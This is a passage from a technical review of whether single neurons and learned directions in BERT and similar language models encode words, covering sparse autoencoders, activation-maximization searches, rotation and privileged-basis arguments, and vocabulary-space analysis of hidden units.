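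The single-neuron results from BERT fit only some kinds of mixture, according to a new estimate that does not come from any of the studies. Unrelated words in BERT's embedding space have a similarity of about 0.15 because they share a common direction. This shared part accumulates when many word vectors are added, so the sum has a similarity of at least 0.39 (the square root of 0.15) to each of its words, no matter how many there are. The learned inputs of Baeumel and colleagues have an average similarity of only 0.124 to the nearest token, so a typical one can't be a simple sum of words. It could be a sum of some words minus a similar number of others, which cancels the shared part. With equal weights, a mixture of about 55 words would give the observed similarity.

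This doesn't show that the learned inputs are such mixtures. A random vector with 768 numbers has a similarity of about 0.15 to the nearest of 30,522 other random vectors, which is at least as high as the similarity between the learned inputs and their nearest words. Cosine similarity to the nearest word therefore can't distinguish a balanced mixture of 55 words from a vector unrelated to words. Polysemantic neurons are plausible in BERT, and Durrani and colleagues found that many of its important neurons serve several grammatical labels. But the direct evidence of superposition comes from toy networks.

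### Directions in BERT that match words and sentence patterns

If concepts lie along directions that don't line up with neurons, researchers have to find those directions, as Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) did for BERT-base in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They followed earlier work on context-independent word vectors, which had described "apple" as a weighted sum of components for fruit, organisms, desserts, mobile technology and a remainder.

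Dictionary learning assumes that each vector $x$ in BERT is approximately a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$x \approx \sum_c \alpha_c\, \Phi_c, \qquad \alpha_c \ge 0$$

Each $\Phi_c$ is a direction of 768 numbers, which Yun and colleagues call a transformer factor, and $\alpha_c$ is how strongly it is present. Training alternates between two steps. With the directions fixed, it finds for each vector the coefficients that minimize

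$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \Phi\alpha \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \alpha_c$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. The method then holds the coefficients fixed and adjusts the directions to improve the reconstruction. Yun and colleagues learned one set of directions for all layers so they could follow a factor through the network. They also gave frequent words less weight in training to keep "the" and "a" from dominating the result.

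Some of the factors match individual words. Factor 30, for example, responds to "left". In the embedding it responds about equally to every meaning, but by layer 4 it responds mainly to the verb, as in "the employees left". Yun and colleagues used only the factor's coefficient at layer 4 to classify each "left" as a verb or not, in text with hand-labelled parts of speech. The F1 score, which combines the share of verbs found with the share of verb guesses that were right, was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. The comparison slightly favors the factor, because its classifier had to handle only one word, while the other system labels any word.

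Other factors respond to "mind", "park" and "light". The "light" factor is labelled as the noun for what makes things visible, but its strongest examples at layer 4 also include a light-brown car, light horsemen and a light-industrial building. It seems to respond to the word "light" in several senses, which makes it a better example of something in BERT that stands for a word, though a weaker example of separating meanings. A factor for plants responds to "tree", "trees" and "plants", so it is closer to a concept.

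Many of the factors that peak in later layers match patterns longer than a word. Yun and colleagues took the 200 strongest examples for each factor in several layers and counted how many fit its label:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement with its conversion in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
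| Two consecutive years naming a football season | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| Something unfortunate happening | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They also describe factors that cover longer stretches of text, including one for text that repeats itself and one for the opening of a biography.

For one factor, labelled "consecutive adjectives", they varied a sentence from a music review and measured how the factor's coefficient changed. The coefficient was 9.5 for the original sentence, which praised an album as full of "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun" songs. It was 9.2 with other positive adjectives, 8.2 with negative ones and 6.2 with neutral ones, while an unrelated sentence gave 0. Removing the first three adjectives lowered it only to 7.8, although little of the series was left. The factor may respond more to the language of reviews than to adjectives in a row.

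Only Yun and colleagues, of the researchers covered here, looked for words along directions in BERT, and they found some. This supports the view that BERT represents at least some words without giving each its own neuron, but it is weaker support for the claim that single neurons mean nothing. They write that single output coordinates are not "semantically meaningful", but don't report how many they inspected or how often a label fit. Their figures for factors also cover only the strongest examples, so they don't show what happens at moderate levels. They also didn't test whether changing a factor affects BERT's predictions, so their results don't show whether BERT uses these directions.

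### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also describes activations as a sum of a few learned directions, but uses a network to compute the coefficients. An encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat h = b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, which researchers usually call features. Yun and colleagues solved a separate optimization problem for every vector, with up to 1,000 steps. An encoder needs only one pass, so it is practical for much larger models and sets of features. Its coefficients can be less accurate, though, because the same encoder computes them for every input.

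This approach became very popular. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and describes two problems that would affect a search for a sofa feature. In splitting, several features share one concept, so there might be separate features for sofas in shops and sofas in living rooms. In absorption, a specialized feature takes over part of a broader one. A furniture feature might stay at zero on "sofa" because a sofa feature already covers it, so an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent.

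It is also hard to tell whether the features come from the model or from the method. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment by Chen and colleagues on artificial data built from 128 known directions. One common type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Nobody knows how many features per input would be right for a real language model.

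If an autoencoder's features are really in the model, retraining the autoencoder from a different random start should give mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% reappeared, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The rest might still be real, since a large set of overlapping directions could allow several equally good descriptions, but it would be hard to call any one of these features the unit that encodes a word.

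Comparisons with random networks are more worrying. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves parts of the autoencoder at random values and trains the rest. In a test that predicts a property of the text from the five most useful features, these versions came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe work by Heap and colleagues, who randomized the language model instead and got similar overall interpretability scores in several settings. A feature with a plausible label may therefore reflect structure that exists before any training. Neither the searches for expert units in BERT nor Yun and colleagues' study included a comparison with random networks.

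Simpler methods often do at least as well as sparse autoencoders when there is a specific concept to find. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites results by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than logistic regression on the original activations, even when data was scarce or mislabelled. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to control which language Llama 3.1 8B, a text-generating model, answers in. Changing activations by the difference between two averages, much as Antverg and Belinkov did in BERT, scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same technique on autoencoder features. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the features may not explain the whole gap.

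The features can still be useful for exploration because an autoencoder, unlike a classifier, can find patterns that nobody thought to look for, as dictionary learning did with converted measurements in BERT. But the results mean that claiming a direction encodes something requires stronger evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask that a label correctly predict activations on new examples, including difficult near misses, and that claims about what the model uses be backed by controlled interventions. Even a successful intervention can mislead. They describe a case by Makelov and colleagues in which changing a direction altered a model's answer through a previously inactive route.

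Most of this evidence comes from text generators such as Llama and Gemma. One study in the survey, by Kim and colleagues, used a model closer in design to BERT, multilingual-e5, which turns whole passages into vectors for search. They used an autoencoder to remove features associated with a passage's language and so improve search across languages. These features describe whole passages, so the result provides little evidence about words. For words in BERT, the main evidence for directions is still the 2021 dictionary, and no one has tested how many of its factors would hold up in both a second training run and a comparison with an untrained BERT.

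## Whether an input that is no word is fair evidence

Baeumel and colleagues argue that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. Their evidence is that learned inputs can excite neurons about 33 times as strongly as the best tokens do, and these inputs are not close to any word. A critic could accept these measurements but object that BERT never receives such inputs in practice, so a neuron's response to them shows nothing about language.

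The argument for counting these inputs is that a neuron is, mathematically, a function that assigns a number to every possible input, and the 30,522 tokens are only a few of those inputs. Looking only at ordinary text can miss part of what a neuron responds to. Poerner and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both food and sport. Because the two topics seldom appear together, the corpus sentences that activate the neuron most may show only one of them.

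The argument against counting a non-word input as fair evidence is that training adjusted BERT's weights only on inputs made from real tokens, so a neuron's response to anything else is a by-product that training never corrected. A neuron may therefore encode a word even if it responds most strongly to an input that isn't one.

Researchers can sidestep the dispute by requiring real tokens, as the two earlier attempts at activation maximization on language models did.

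### Forcing the learned input to become a token

Gradient ascent usually reaches a single token by starting with a blend of tokens and gradually making it less blended. The search keeps one score per token. The softmax function raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. BERT receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings.

Softmax alone doesn't guarantee a readable result, because the best blend may give thousands of tokens a little weight each. Poerner and colleagues therefore used a variant called Gumbel-softmax:

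$$p^{\text{gbl}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log p + g}{\tau}\right), \qquad g_v = -\log(-\log u_v)$$

Here $p$ is the list of softmax weights, and $u_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each token $v$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the result spreads over the tokens. It starts high and falls during the search.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "sofa", "couch" and "tariff", with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random terms $g$ happen to be 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. Adding these to the logarithms of the weights gives −0.49, −0.70 and −1.71. The blend that BERT receives then depends on the temperature:

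| Temperature | sofa | couch | tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the input is already close to the one-hot vector for "sofa". With other random terms, "couch" or "tariff" could have come first. Over many draws, each token comes first in proportion to its weight, so "tariff" would come first a fifth of the time. The noise lets the search keep trying tokens that don't currently have the highest score, and the gradient can still pass through the blend to adjust the scores.

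### Where it worked

Poerner and colleagues tested the method on Imaginet, a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. Its two recurrent networks read a caption one word at a time. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the picture. They learned five-word inputs and compared them with the five-word caption sequences that activated each neuron most.

They learned the input in four ways: changing the embeddings directly, changing the token weights freely, passing the weights through softmax, and using Gumbel-softmax. They converted every result to real words before measuring its activation. Only Gumbel-softmax produced higher activation than text from the corpus. Baeumel and colleagues later used essentially the free-weslights method on BERT, but without converting the results to words. The method's failure here after conversion shows how much activation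 can be lost in that step.

For one neuron, the best sequence in the corpus was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4, while the learned sequence, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.5. (The misspelling comes from the model's vocabulary.) In the seven published examples, the learned sequences produced activations 16% to 43% higher than the best corpus sequences. Judging by the captions, another neuron seemed to respond to horse racing, but its learned input also contained a word for motorbikes. This supports the idea that inputs nobody would write can correct a misleading label.

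The success is little evidence about whether hidden neurons encode words. The "race" neuron is one of the outputs Imaginet uses to predict the next word, so it corresponds to a word by design. In the hidden layers, the researchers tested groups of neurons instead of single ones, because a single neuron there easily reaches its maximum activation.

### Where it failed

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied Gumbel-softmax to BERT. They started the search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. Since the search was free to change words, it should have done at least as well as those sentences, but it often ended with a lower activation than it started with. In one successful run, it raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570. Changing one word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, though still not reliably. They don't give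 a success rate.

They diagnosed two problems by looking at individual runs. In the first, they let the search change one word of a sentence and separately tried every vocabulary item in that position. "Hands" activated the neuron most, but the search gave that word very little weight early on. As the temperature fell, the search could no longer return to "hands" and ended up choosing between the word pieces "##pile", "##gas" and "##gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

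Blends can mislead the search in this way when activation isn't a linear function of the weights. Suppose "tariff" alone gives an activation of 3, "sofa" and "couch" give 1 each, and an equal blend of "sofa" and "couch" gives 4. While blends are allowed, the search moves weight from "tariff" to the other two. When it must end on a single token, "tariff" has almost no weight left, so the search ends on "sofa" or "couch", with an activation of 1.

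The second diagnosis concerned a neuron that responded strongly to "for". The tokens with embeddings most similar to that of "for" barely activated it, and none of those shown would have been among its top thirty. Gradient ascent follows a slope, so it can easily miss a peak that covers only one token.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) points to the same difficulty in a newer model, the text generator Gemma 2 2B. The paper searched for text that activates the model's sparse-autoencoder features and checked how well the gradient predicts which replacement tokens will help. Among the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest for a position, those near the top were not much more likely to improve the activation than those near the bottom, though they accounted for more of the large improvements.

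One neuron responds to "for" but not to the neighbouring tokens, as a word neuron would be expected to. This is some evidence against the view that no neuron stands for a word. But it is only one neuron in one sentence, chosen to illustrate a failure, and Bäuerle and Wexler don't report what else activated it.

They had more success matching a whole layer. They ran a sentence through BERT, saved the activations of one layer, and then, starting from a random sentence, searched for an input that would reproduce them. This recovered many of the original words, especially from early layers. In some later layers, the search found similar words instead, such as "venues" for "sites". Gradient search can therefore find words in BERT when it has enough activations to match, and a single neuron provides far fewer than a whole layer. This fits the finding that groups of 250 neurons often lead back to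 a word.

### How a free input leaves the words behind

Baeumel and colleagues use free weights, so their search can reach any point in the embedding space, whereas softmax weights would keep the input between the embeddings of real tokens.

A toy vocabulary with two-number embeddings shows the difference between softmax weights and free weights. Let "sofa" be (1, 0), "tariff" (0, 1) and "couch" (1, 1). Softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so they can only produce points inside the triangle formed by these three embeddings. Free weights can be any numbers, so they can also produce points outside it, such as (−3, 2), which is −3 times "sofa" plus 2 times "tariff". BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, so free weights on 768 tokens with linearly independent embeddings can produce every point in the space. The vocabulary has 30,522 tokens to choose from.

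Because of the spare tokens, the weights are also not unique. The point (−3, 2) can also be written as −5 times "sofa" plus 2 times "couch", with no "tariff". In BERT, infinitely many lists of weights produce the same embedding, so a large weight on "sofa" in a learned input would not show that the neuron has anything to do with sofas. Baeumel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing embeddings instead of weights.

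The remaining limit is LayerNorm, which gives every input a length of about 27.7 before applying its learned scale and offset. The learned inputs still end up longer than the top tokens, which must be due to their direction, since more of their length lies in coordinates where the learned scale is large. Ignoring the offsets, a typical learned input keeps 79% of its length after scaling, and a typical top token keeps 61%.

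Large weights can make the weighted sum of token vectors very long. The position and segment vectors are added before normalization, so they then make up only a tiny part of the result, whereas a real token in the same place always carries them at full strength. A learned input may therefore lack a normal position signal, besides not being a word, which gives the critic another reason to doubt that BERT processes it normally.

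### What chance alone would give

A similarity of 0.12 or a 33-fold gap is hard to judge without knowing what a neuron unrelated to words would produce. The next two calculations do not come from any of the studies. Both assume that token embeddings are independent random vectors.

The first explains the figure of 0.15 for the similarity between a random vector and the nearest word. Two random vectors of 768 numbers have an average similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of

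$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.036$$

The highest of 30,522 independent draws from a bell curve is typically about 4.1 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying 4.1 by 0.036 gives 0.15.

The measured similarities, 0.124 on average and 0.159 in the last layer, are close to this. With 30,522 candidates, the words listed as nearest to the learned inputs are probably nearest by little more than chance. This supports Baeumel and colleagues' opinion that such words are meaningless as labels.

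Real embeddings are not independent, which lowers the baseline slightly. If the direction that all words share accounts for 15% of each embedding's squared length, the baseline drops to about 0.14. Near-duplicates such as "couch" and "sofa" lower it further, but having 10,000 independent embeddings instead of 30,522 would reduce it by only about 0.01. The last layer's value is slightly above all of these baselines, so its learned inputs may have a weak connection with words. Comparing a few thousand random vectors with BERT's actual embeddings would give an exact baseline within minutes.

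The second calculation compares activations in a linear neuron, whose activation is the dot product of the embedding with a fixed list of weights. Suppose the weights point in a random direction. If any input is allowed, the best one points in the same direction and has a cosine similarity of 1 to the weights, while the top token has a similarity of only about 0.15. At equal length, the unrestricted input activates the neuron roughly seven times as strongly as the token.

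Even a simple neuron that isn't aimed at any word would respond about seven times as strongly to a free input as to any word. If the free input is also 1.29 times as long, as in BERT, the neuron would respond almost nine times as strongly. Words would use 11% to 15% of this neuron's range, so it is better to compare the measured 3% with those figures than with 100%.

The observed gap is still about four times as large as the baseline that includes length, probably because of BERT's nonlinear functions. Each output coordinate adds up contributions from 3,072 hidden units. A free input can be chosen to activate many of the units that raise the coordinate while leaving others inactive, but a word's combination of active units can't be tuned this way. If so, much of the gap reflects the network's flexibility rather than what the neuron encodes.

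A linear neuron tuned exactly to "sofa" would have almost no gap, so the measurements are evidence against word neurons in that strict sense. They are weaker evidence that training gave the neurons some other meaning. Learning inputs for a copy of BERT with random weights could test this. Doing so for fifty neurons would take 250,000 updates, about a twentieth as many as the original experiment.

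### Adversarial inputs and regularizers

Baeumel and colleagues concede that their learned inputs may be adversarial, but they also call them "maximally faithful interpretations" of the neurons. Both descriptions can be true only if "faithful" means only that the input excites the neuron very strongly. An adversarial input does that by definition, but it shows nothing about how the neuron behaves on text.

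The other possibility they raise, that the search found only a local maximum, can't explain why words activate the neurons so weakly. Vocabulary feeding had already tried every token, so a better input that the search missed would only widen the gap between words and the best input. A missed maximum could still affect the comparison of embeddings, because it might lie close to a word without coinciding with one.

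Anyone can check how abnormal the learned inputs are, with little compute, by running the 924 published inputs through BERT and comparing the activations in every layer with those from ordinary sentences. If an input for a neuron in layer 12 pushes most of layer 1 far outside its usual range, the neuron is responding to a disturbance that has passed through eleven layers, and the critic is right to dismiss that input as evidence. If the other activations look ordinary, the objection is much weaker.

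A regularizer would trade some of the activation for a more natural input. For BERT, one could maximize

$$a_i(x) - \lambda\,\Bigl(1 - \max_w \cos\bigl(e(x), e_w\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of the learned input, $e_w$ is that of token $w$, and $\lambda$ sets the price of being unlike any word. This is only one possible form.

Baeumel and colleagues saw higher similarity to words in their first trials with regularizers, but this is not by itself evidence for word neurons, since a large enough $\lambda$ will produce a word for any neuron. The evidence depends on how much the neuron's activation falls as the similarity rises. Suppose the similarity rises from 0.12 to 0.60. If the neuron keeps most of its activation of 42, it has a word-like input that unrestricted search overlooked, but if the activation drops to 2, the word comes from the penalty.

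### Learned text that stays readable

Later methods measure a similar trade-off using real text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, avoid blends altogether, partly because they had not worked on BERT. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimization, looks for a sequence of tokens $t$ that maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

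The first term is the neuron's activation. The second is the average log probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it, so it penalizes gibberish. The search works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of twelve tokens, each with its own value of $\lambda$.
2. Use the gradient to shortlist 512 replacement tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token at a time.
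4. Run the model on all the variants and keep the best one for each $\lambda$.

After 300 rounds, the researcher has a range of prompts, from natural text with moderate activation to nonsense with very high activation. The search uses the gradient only to choose candidates and then runs the model on each one, so the activations it measures come from actual tokens rather than blends of them.

Thompson and colleagues used the method on Pythia-12B, which generates text. One of its hidden units responds strongly to "example", "i.e." and similar phrases, as well as to the misspelling "exmaple". The prompts with the highest activations, around 10, are mostly nonsense but end with phrases such as "so for example". These prompts support accepting unnatural inputs as evidence, because they still point to a sensible label. But the label fits only the highest activations, since many unrelated prompts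 give activations of up to 5. Thompson and colleagues warn that a neuron's strongest inputs may not represent its typical behaviour.

They also ran the method on random directions in Pythia's activations and compared it with a search through 100 million tokens of training text. The learned prompts did better than the corpus when they were allowed to be nonsense, but slightly worse when they had to be about as predictable as ordinary text. So, at least for random directions, the advantage of learned inputs came from text unlike the model's training data. A free input for BERT is much further from normal inputs than these prompts, which are still made of tokens.

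Researchers disagree about whether fluency makes learned text better evidence. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *ContextBench* that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in actual use and reveal more about the underlying mechanism. They extended evolutionary prompt optimization in two ways. In one, a language model periodically rewrites the prompts. In the other, the search keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, and a second model fills in the rest. Both can change several tokens at once, which helps when replacing any single token would make the text worse.

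Cardoso and colleagues tested directly whether fluency helps and found little benefit. They added a fluency penalty to a search that otherwise produced gibberish, and larger penalties led to lower activations. Three raters, one of them an author, then judged prompts for 60 sparse-autoencoder features on a scale from "no discernible pattern" to an obvious match with known examples. The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings, and gibberish that activated a feature more than any example in the dataset usually contained a recognizable pattern.

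If the same holds for BERT, using real tokens matters more than making them read well. But the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and examples from the dataset, and recognizing a pattern is easier than discovering it. Sparse autoencoders are also designed to produce features with one clear meaning, so gibberish that activates an ordinary neuron may be harder to interpret.

A newer approach trains a language model to write the text. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) give the writing model a direction and reward it for text whose activations in Qwen3.6-27B point the same way. For directions taken from real passages, a single attempt reached an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the best match among 10 million tokens of existing text. The generated texts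 were slightly more predictable to another language model than the original passages were, so text can be readable and still match well. However, some readable text was guaranteed to match these directions because they came from real passages, and there is no such guarantee for BERT's neurons.

The method was less successful with sparse-autoencoder features. Eight generated texts were enough to activate 89% of the features, but exceeded the highest activation in the corpus for only 30%. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave the texts to an automated system that describes features, it wrote worse descriptions than it did from ordinary corpus excerpts. Text written to activate a feature can evidently be less informative about it than ordinary text that activates it.

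Their similarity measure would be useful for BERT too. They subtract the average activation from both vectors before comparing them, so that a component shared by all text doesn't affect the result. Subtracting the average word embedding would remove the component that BERT's word embeddings share, and show whether the learned inputs are far from individual words or only from what all words have in common.

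Evolutionary prompt optimization would need one change to work on BERT, which doesn't predict the next word and so can't supply the fluency term. Thompson and colleagues note that a different model can supply it if it uses the same tokens, so someone would have to find or train a small text generator with BERT's vocabulary. Given what Cardoso and colleagues found, another option is to drop the fluency term by setting $\lambda$ to zero and require only that every token be real.

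## Whether the answer depends on which units are called neurons

Even when a test uses real tokens, its result depends on which of BERT's numbers it measures. Baeumel and colleagues measured output coordinates, whereas the knowledge neurons and the unit for plurals are hidden units. A hidden unit that responded only to "sofa" would contribute one of the 3,072 terms in each output coordinate, so a test of output coordinates could easily miss it.

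Output coordinates also differ from hidden units in a more basic way. In principle, one could replace the output coordinates with mixtures of themselves and adjust the weights that follow so that the model computes almost the same thing. This doesn't work for hidden units, because BERT applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately.

### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose a block has two output coordinates, and produces (1, 0) for "sofa" and (0, 1) for "tariff". The first coordinate is a perfect sofa neuron and the second is a perfect tariff neuron. The next layer detects "sofa" with the weights (1, 0) and "tariff" with the weights (0, 1).

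Now rotate both the outputs and the weights by about 53 degrees, which turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) into (−0.8, 0.6). For "sofa", the sofa weights give 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and the tariff weights give −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The next layer gets the same readings as before, but now both coordinates respond to both words. In general, if the next layer multiplies the output $y$ by a matrix $M$, then for any rotation $R$

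$$(yR)(R^\top M) = yM$$

Both versions would do equally well in training.

The result changes if a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate before the next layer reads it. Take a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, as GELU nearly does for large negative numbers. It leaves the original coordinates alone, since none of them is negative, but it damages the rotated ones:

| Word | Rotated coordinates | After the function | Sofa reading | Tariff reading |
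|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| tariff | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.36 |

For the word "tariff", the next layer now gets a higher reading for sofa than for tariff. Renumbering BERT's hidden units would not change its predictions, but rotating them generally would.

Researchers call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis, meaning that the network's design makes features more likely to line up with individual units. A hidden unit can still respond to several unrelated things.

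If BERT's output coordinates were completely arbitrary, the 924 in the 2023 sample would essentially be random axes. Few random axes would line up with a word even if BERT had a separate direction for every word, so the negative result would be unsurprising.

### How arbitrary BERT's coordinates are

Rotating a whole model requires applying the same rotation to the embeddings, all the layers and the output layer, because each block adds its output to its input. *ARO* (2026) describes how this works in models that use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by a measure of its length. A rotation doesn't change length, so the rotated model computes the same function.

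BERT's LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the 768 coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. The subtraction rules out some rotations, and the scales rule out more. If LayerNorm stretches one coordinate three times as much as another, a rotated model would have to stretch along a diagonal, which LayerNorm can't do. The next weights can't fully compensate, because BERT also adds the scaled vector to the next block's output. An exact rotation is therefore possible only among coordinates with equal scales. Coordinates 308 and 381, which Kovaleva and colleagues picked out by their unusual scales and offsets, are clearly not interchangeable with the rest.

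The training algorithm matters too. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT with Adam, which sets each weight's step size from that weight's recent gradients, whereas plain gradient descent uses one step size for all weights. According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), renumbering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, but a general rotation does. In a small experiment, such a rotation changed the matrix that Adam learned by about a third of its size. Gradient descent was unaffected apart from rounding errors.

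Adam also depends on the axes when it trains a language model. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 significantly worse when the researchers rotated the model's parameters.

Some coordinates stand out in the vectors that transformer layers pass on, although theory suggests that they shouldn't. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer and confidently rules out layer normalization and rounding errors as the source. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports the Adam explanation with a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. No coordinates stood out when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. Layer normalization could still matter more in BERT, where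 its learned scales act directly on the vectors passed between layers.

BERT's output coordinates are therefore probably not arbitrary. But the clearest evidence is a few extreme coordinates that vary with position and frequency, which gives no reason to expect a coordinate for "sofa".

### More experts where the layer expands

Suau and colleagues searched both hidden units and output coordinates for expert units, which rank sentences containing a concept above those without it. In a model with BERT-base's dimensions, the candidates in each layer are the 2,304 numbers that the self-attention block computes first, that block's 768 outputs, and the feed-forward block's 3,072 hidden units and 768 output coordinates.

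Using a threshold of 0.95 for average precision, Suau and colleagues found experts for more than ten times as many concepts among the hidden units of GPT-2 large as in either set of outputs, and for about 3.5 times as many as in the first set of numbers in the self-attention block. They describe a similar distribution in RoBERTa-large, which shares BERT's design, with most concepts in the two sets that expand the vector.

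In GPT-2 large, the hidden units cover more than ten times as many concepts as the output coordinates. The number of candidates explains part of this difference. There are four times as many hidden units as output coordinates, so if every unit had the same independent chance of being an expert, the hidden units would cover at most about four times as many concepts.

Like the hidden units, the first set of self-attention numbers is large, but no nonlinear function acts on each of its numbers separately. It is three times the size of either set of outputs, and the reported ratios imply that it covers at least about 2.9 times as many concepts. Size alone could therefore explain its advantage, but not the hidden units' advantage. This fits the rotation argument, although the ratios are approximate and come from one model.

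So Baeumel and colleagues got their negative result in a part of BERT where expert units are scarce, although a hidden unit can be an expert unit without being a word neuron.

### Comparing a unit's weights with the vocabulary

Hidden units have another advantage for this question, which is that researchers can compare their weights with words without running the model. Each hidden unit has an input pattern $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$, both with 768 numbers, just like a row $E_w$ of the embedding table. Two dot products give the comparison:

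$$\text{input score} = k_i \cdot E_w, \qquad \text{output score} = v_i \cdot E_w$$

A high input score suggests that the token $w$ activates the unit, and a high output score suggests that the active unit makes the model more likely to predict $w$. For example, if the output vector is (1.5, 0.5, −1) and the toy embeddings are (2, 1, 0) for "sofa" and (0, 1, 2) for "tariff", the output scores are 3.5 and −1.5. These scores suggest that the active unit makes the model more likely to predict "sofa" and less likely to predict "tariff".

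The output score makes sense for BERT because the model uses the same table to read tokens and to predict them, as *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) points out. That paper splits BERT's final vectors into parts and finds that predictions of hidden words are most accurate only when the feed-forward part is included. Geva and colleagues studied a text generator and found that, in the upper layers, a unit's output vector tended to favour the words that follow the text patterns the unit matches.

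In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Dar, Geva and colleagues applied this comparison to all of a model's weights, leaving out biases and normalization for simplicity. In GPT-2 medium, about 5% of hidden units had at least a 15% overlap between their 100 highest-scoring tokens on the input side and their 100 highest-scoring tokens on the output side. The random examples they show from this group often have a topic, such as media, months or organs. The top tokens for unit 400 in layer 21 include "July", "February", "January" and "November", so it is a unit for months rather than for a single word.

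Dar and colleagues also compared two copies of BERT trained from different random initial weights. Hidden units have no fixed order, so unit 400 in one copy needn't correspond to unit 400 in the other. They instead described the units of both copies by their scores on the shared vocabulary, then averaged the similarities over pairs of layers. Each layer in one copy matched the same layer in the other well. This is evidence that BERT's hidden units, as a population, have a stable relationship to words, but an average over whole layers doesn't show that any single unit encodes a particular word.

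The scores are also less exact for BERT than for the GPT-2 models. BERT's output layer transforms and normalizes the final vector once more before comparing it with the embeddings, and later layers may change what a unit adds. Comparisons between input patterns and words should be most reliable in the first few layers, since Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's vectors stay close to their input embeddings up to the fourth layer.

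### A unit for "an"

The hidden unit that most clearly matches a word is unit 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 large. Its output vector scores much higher for "an" than for any other token except variants such as "An", and no other hidden unit in the model scores as high for "an".

Researchers found the unit with a pair of prompts. GPT-2 predicted "an" after a prompt about an apple and "a" after one about a lemon. The researchers then reran the lemon prompt but gave the unit the activation it had in the apple prompt. This restored 50% of the difference between the model's scores for "an" and "a". Doing the same for the entire feed-forward layer restored 49%, so the other 5,119 hidden units in the layer contributed nothing on balance.

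In about 10 million tokens of other text from varied sources, GPT-2 also predicted "an" more often as the unit's activation rose, and it always predicted "an" at the highest activations. But the model predicted "an" only about 1,500 times, although the word occurs about 12,000 times in that text, so the unit is far from detecting every place where "an" belongs.

Unit 892 is strongly active just before "an", so it represents a word that the model is about to produce, as a knowledge neuron might in BERT. Vocabulary feeding could overlook such a unit because it measures how the unit responds to "an" itself.

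A search for other single-token units found several that closely follow their token, including one for "i". But a unit that seemed to match "though" also predicted "however". The model has about 184,000 hidden units, so a few clean examples are weak evidence about a typical one.

### Splitting a unit into groups of tokens

The best evidence about typical hidden units comes from random samples of them in two newer text generators, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, which splits a unit's weights into directions that each favour a small group of tokens. The method requires no input text.

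ROTATE measures how far a few tokens dominate a list of scores by their kurtosis. For scores $z_w$ with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this is

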